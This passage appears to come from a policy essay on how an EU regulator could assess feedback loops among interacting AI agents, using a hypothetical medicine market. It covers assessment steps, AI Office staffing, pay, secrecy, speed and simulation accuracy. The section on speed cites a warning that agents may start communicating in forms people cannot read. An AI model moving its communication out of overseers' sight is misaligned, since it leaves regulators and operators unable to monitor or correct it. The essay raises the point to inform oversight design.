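None of the three proposals sets out how a regulator would assess a whole market. For the medicine market, it could proceed as follows.

1. Map which agents meet. The assessors list what each system reads and what it changes. A's agents read news and change orders, B's read orders and change prices, and C's reads prices and changes the news. This list need not contain any company's response figures, yet it already reveals a closed loop. It also saves work, because in most pairs of systems neither is likely to affect anything that the other reads or needs.

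2. Gather logs from the systems on the loop. Logs from a real scare are hard to interpret, because alarm, orders and prices all rise together, and A's agents might be reacting to prices as well as to alarm. The assessors therefore also need to rerun each agent with one input changed at a time.

3. Simulate the population. The assessors run the real agents together for many rounds and vary how many there are, which versions they use and what instructions they have.

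4. Stress-test it. The assessors try a bigger rumour, a factory closure or a second news agent. An agent that reacts mildly to a 10% rise in alarm might react much more strongly to a 30% rise.

5. Publish the findings. Companies need to know that the loop exists and when it becomes dangerous. Publishing the product of the three figures, 1.056, would give something away, since A could divide it by its own 0.8 and learn that B's and C's figures multiply to 1.32. In a loop of two systems, each company could work out the other's figure exactly. For small loops, the assessors should probably publish only whether a scare grows or fades.

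6. Order changes. Any one company could stop the growth with a cut of slightly over 5%, or all three could cut their figures by 2%, which would bring the product down to 0.994. Equal cuts of 5% would leave a safer margin. The product would then be 0.905, and a scare that started at 10% above normal would fade to 3.7% after ten rounds.

Equal cuts may not be the cheapest solution, though they are easy to defend when nobody is at fault. If C could fix the problem by editing one line of its agent's instructions, while A and B would lose sales, it would make more sense for C to change and for A and B to share the cost. The assessors would also have to recheck the loop after major updates.

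The last step is the hardest to take under existing law. Authorities can order changes to a high-risk system even when it complies with the Act, and the Commission can request mitigation from a model provider, but neither power covers the three products in the medicine market. A new law would have to let a regulator order a change without proving a breach, entitle each company to a hearing, and specify who pays.

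In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council let a company under investigation offer commitments that the AI Office can make binding. A, B and C could each offer a small cut, and none could later reverse it quietly. At present, however, the Office can make commitments binding only when it suspects a company has broken the Act.

### Staff, pay and computing power

The most immediate objection is that the AI Office has too few people. In September 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It appears to have missed that target. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that, after revelations about the Mythos model, Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office had more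 than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit.

Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety and compliance units have 71 people combined, and that about 40 more posts are expected in 2027. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone and 200 to implement the whole Act. None of these figures includes a team for ecosystem-level assessments.

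Pay makes recruitment harder. Gardhouse and colleagues compared annual salaries for technical staff, converted to US dollars.

| Employer | Typical range |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR | $200,000 to $340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000 |

The UK institute is the most informative comparison because it is also a public body. The EU could raise its pay considerably without trying to match the companies.

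The staffing objection has a few possible answers. The Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office "adequate resources", though it leaves the amount to the normal budget process. The Office can also appoint outside experts, but it must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI provider in the past 12 months, which could make it harder to appoint evaluators who already know the models well. Finally, the Office could start with one market, such as medicine. Assessing that market would require economists and people who understand pharmacies at least as much as specialists in frontier models, and the first two groups are probably easier to hire.

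The Office would also need a lot of computing power to run tests with many agents. Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear plan for how it will get this, whereas the UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers. When the European Commission requests access to a model, its rules on evaluations let it specify the speed and capacity that the provider must supply, so some of the work could run on providers' machines.

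### Trade secrets, borders and speed

Companies would worry about giving a regulator the details of their agents. A regulator can compare rivals' secrets without showing them to the rivals, which is one of the main reasons to use a public body. Existing rules require outside evaluators to keep what they learn confidential. If the Commission brings a case against a provider, normally only named outside lawyers and experts get full access to the case file.

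A central store of detailed figures on AI systems would attract hackers, and deep access to models can itself create security weaknesses, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out. The assessors should therefore collect these figures only for systems that the first step has identified as part of a loop.

The AI Act applies to companies outside the EU if they sell AI there or if people in the EU use their systems' output, so being based in California would not by itself exempt a company. But the Commission must rely on national authorities for any physical coercion. Some companies also have no role under the Act. For example, an agent may depend on a search tool or payment service whose maker is neither a model provider nor a system provider, and the assessors would have to get that company's records by agreement or through another law.

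A stronger objection is that a public body may act too slowly. If a national authority asks the AI Office to investigate a system the Office supervises, the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. At one round an hour, the medicine loop would complete about 2,900 rounds in that time. Nugteren warns that exchanges between agents may become too fast and too numerous for people to review, and that agents may start communicating in forms people cannot read.

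An ecosystem-level assessment therefore could not stop a scare already under way. But the loop lasts as long as the agents' settings do, so finding it after one scare could prevent the next. The assessors would not need to read the agents' messages if they could measure what went in and what came out. To handle emergencies, the regulator would need to set automatic limits beforehand. Gardhouse and colleagues note that an emergency stop works only if someone can specify its trigger in advance, which is easier for a price than for a clinic's bookings.

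### How accurate a simulation has to be

Small measurement errors can make a simulation give the wrong answer. Suppose assessors measure each of the three figures in the medicine market to within 5%. The true product could then be anywhere from about 0.91 to 1.22, so they could not tell whether the scare would grow or fade. To be sure that it would grow, they would have to measure all three figures to within about 1.8%. That precision is hard to achieve when companies keep updating their agents and shoppers' habits change.

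The assessors could still give useful advice without a precise forecast. Cutting any of the three figures in this loop lowers the product, whatever the other two are. An official who was unsure whether the product was 0.91 or 1.22 could reasonably ask for a cheap cut as a precaution. An expensive cut would need better evidence, which a small trial in one region might provide.

This reply is weaker where researchers don't yet know which changes help. In the experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, adding a lead agent improved the use of a shared token budget but did almost nothing to reduce failed group bookings. For agents like these, a regulator should test a remedy on the actual systems before ordering it. The regulator should also publish its predictions and later compare them with what happened, so that others can judge how much to trust the next simulation.

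### Whether companies would stop looking

If a regulator searched for harms between systems, companies might do less of that work themselves. Company A could tell its customers that the AI Office had examined the medicine market, and if a patient later sued, it might use the Office's report as evidence that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

If a regulator led companies to stop looking for loops, the effect would depend on how many they find now. Suppose companies find 40% of loops, and a regulator would find half of those they miss. Together they would find 70%. If companies then stopped looking, the regulator would still find 50%, which is more than companies find now. But if companies already found 60%, the share found would fall to 50%. For harms that cross several companies, 40% seems more likely than 60%, since each company can see so little of the loop.

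A regulator could also discourage companies from relaxing their own assessments. It could list the systems and conditions it had not tested, and refuse to certify any market or product as safe. Providers' existing duties to analyse interactions should stay in force, so that the regulator's work adds to theirs. A published warning would strengthen the companies' incentives, because A could no longer plausibly claim the loop was unforeseeable.
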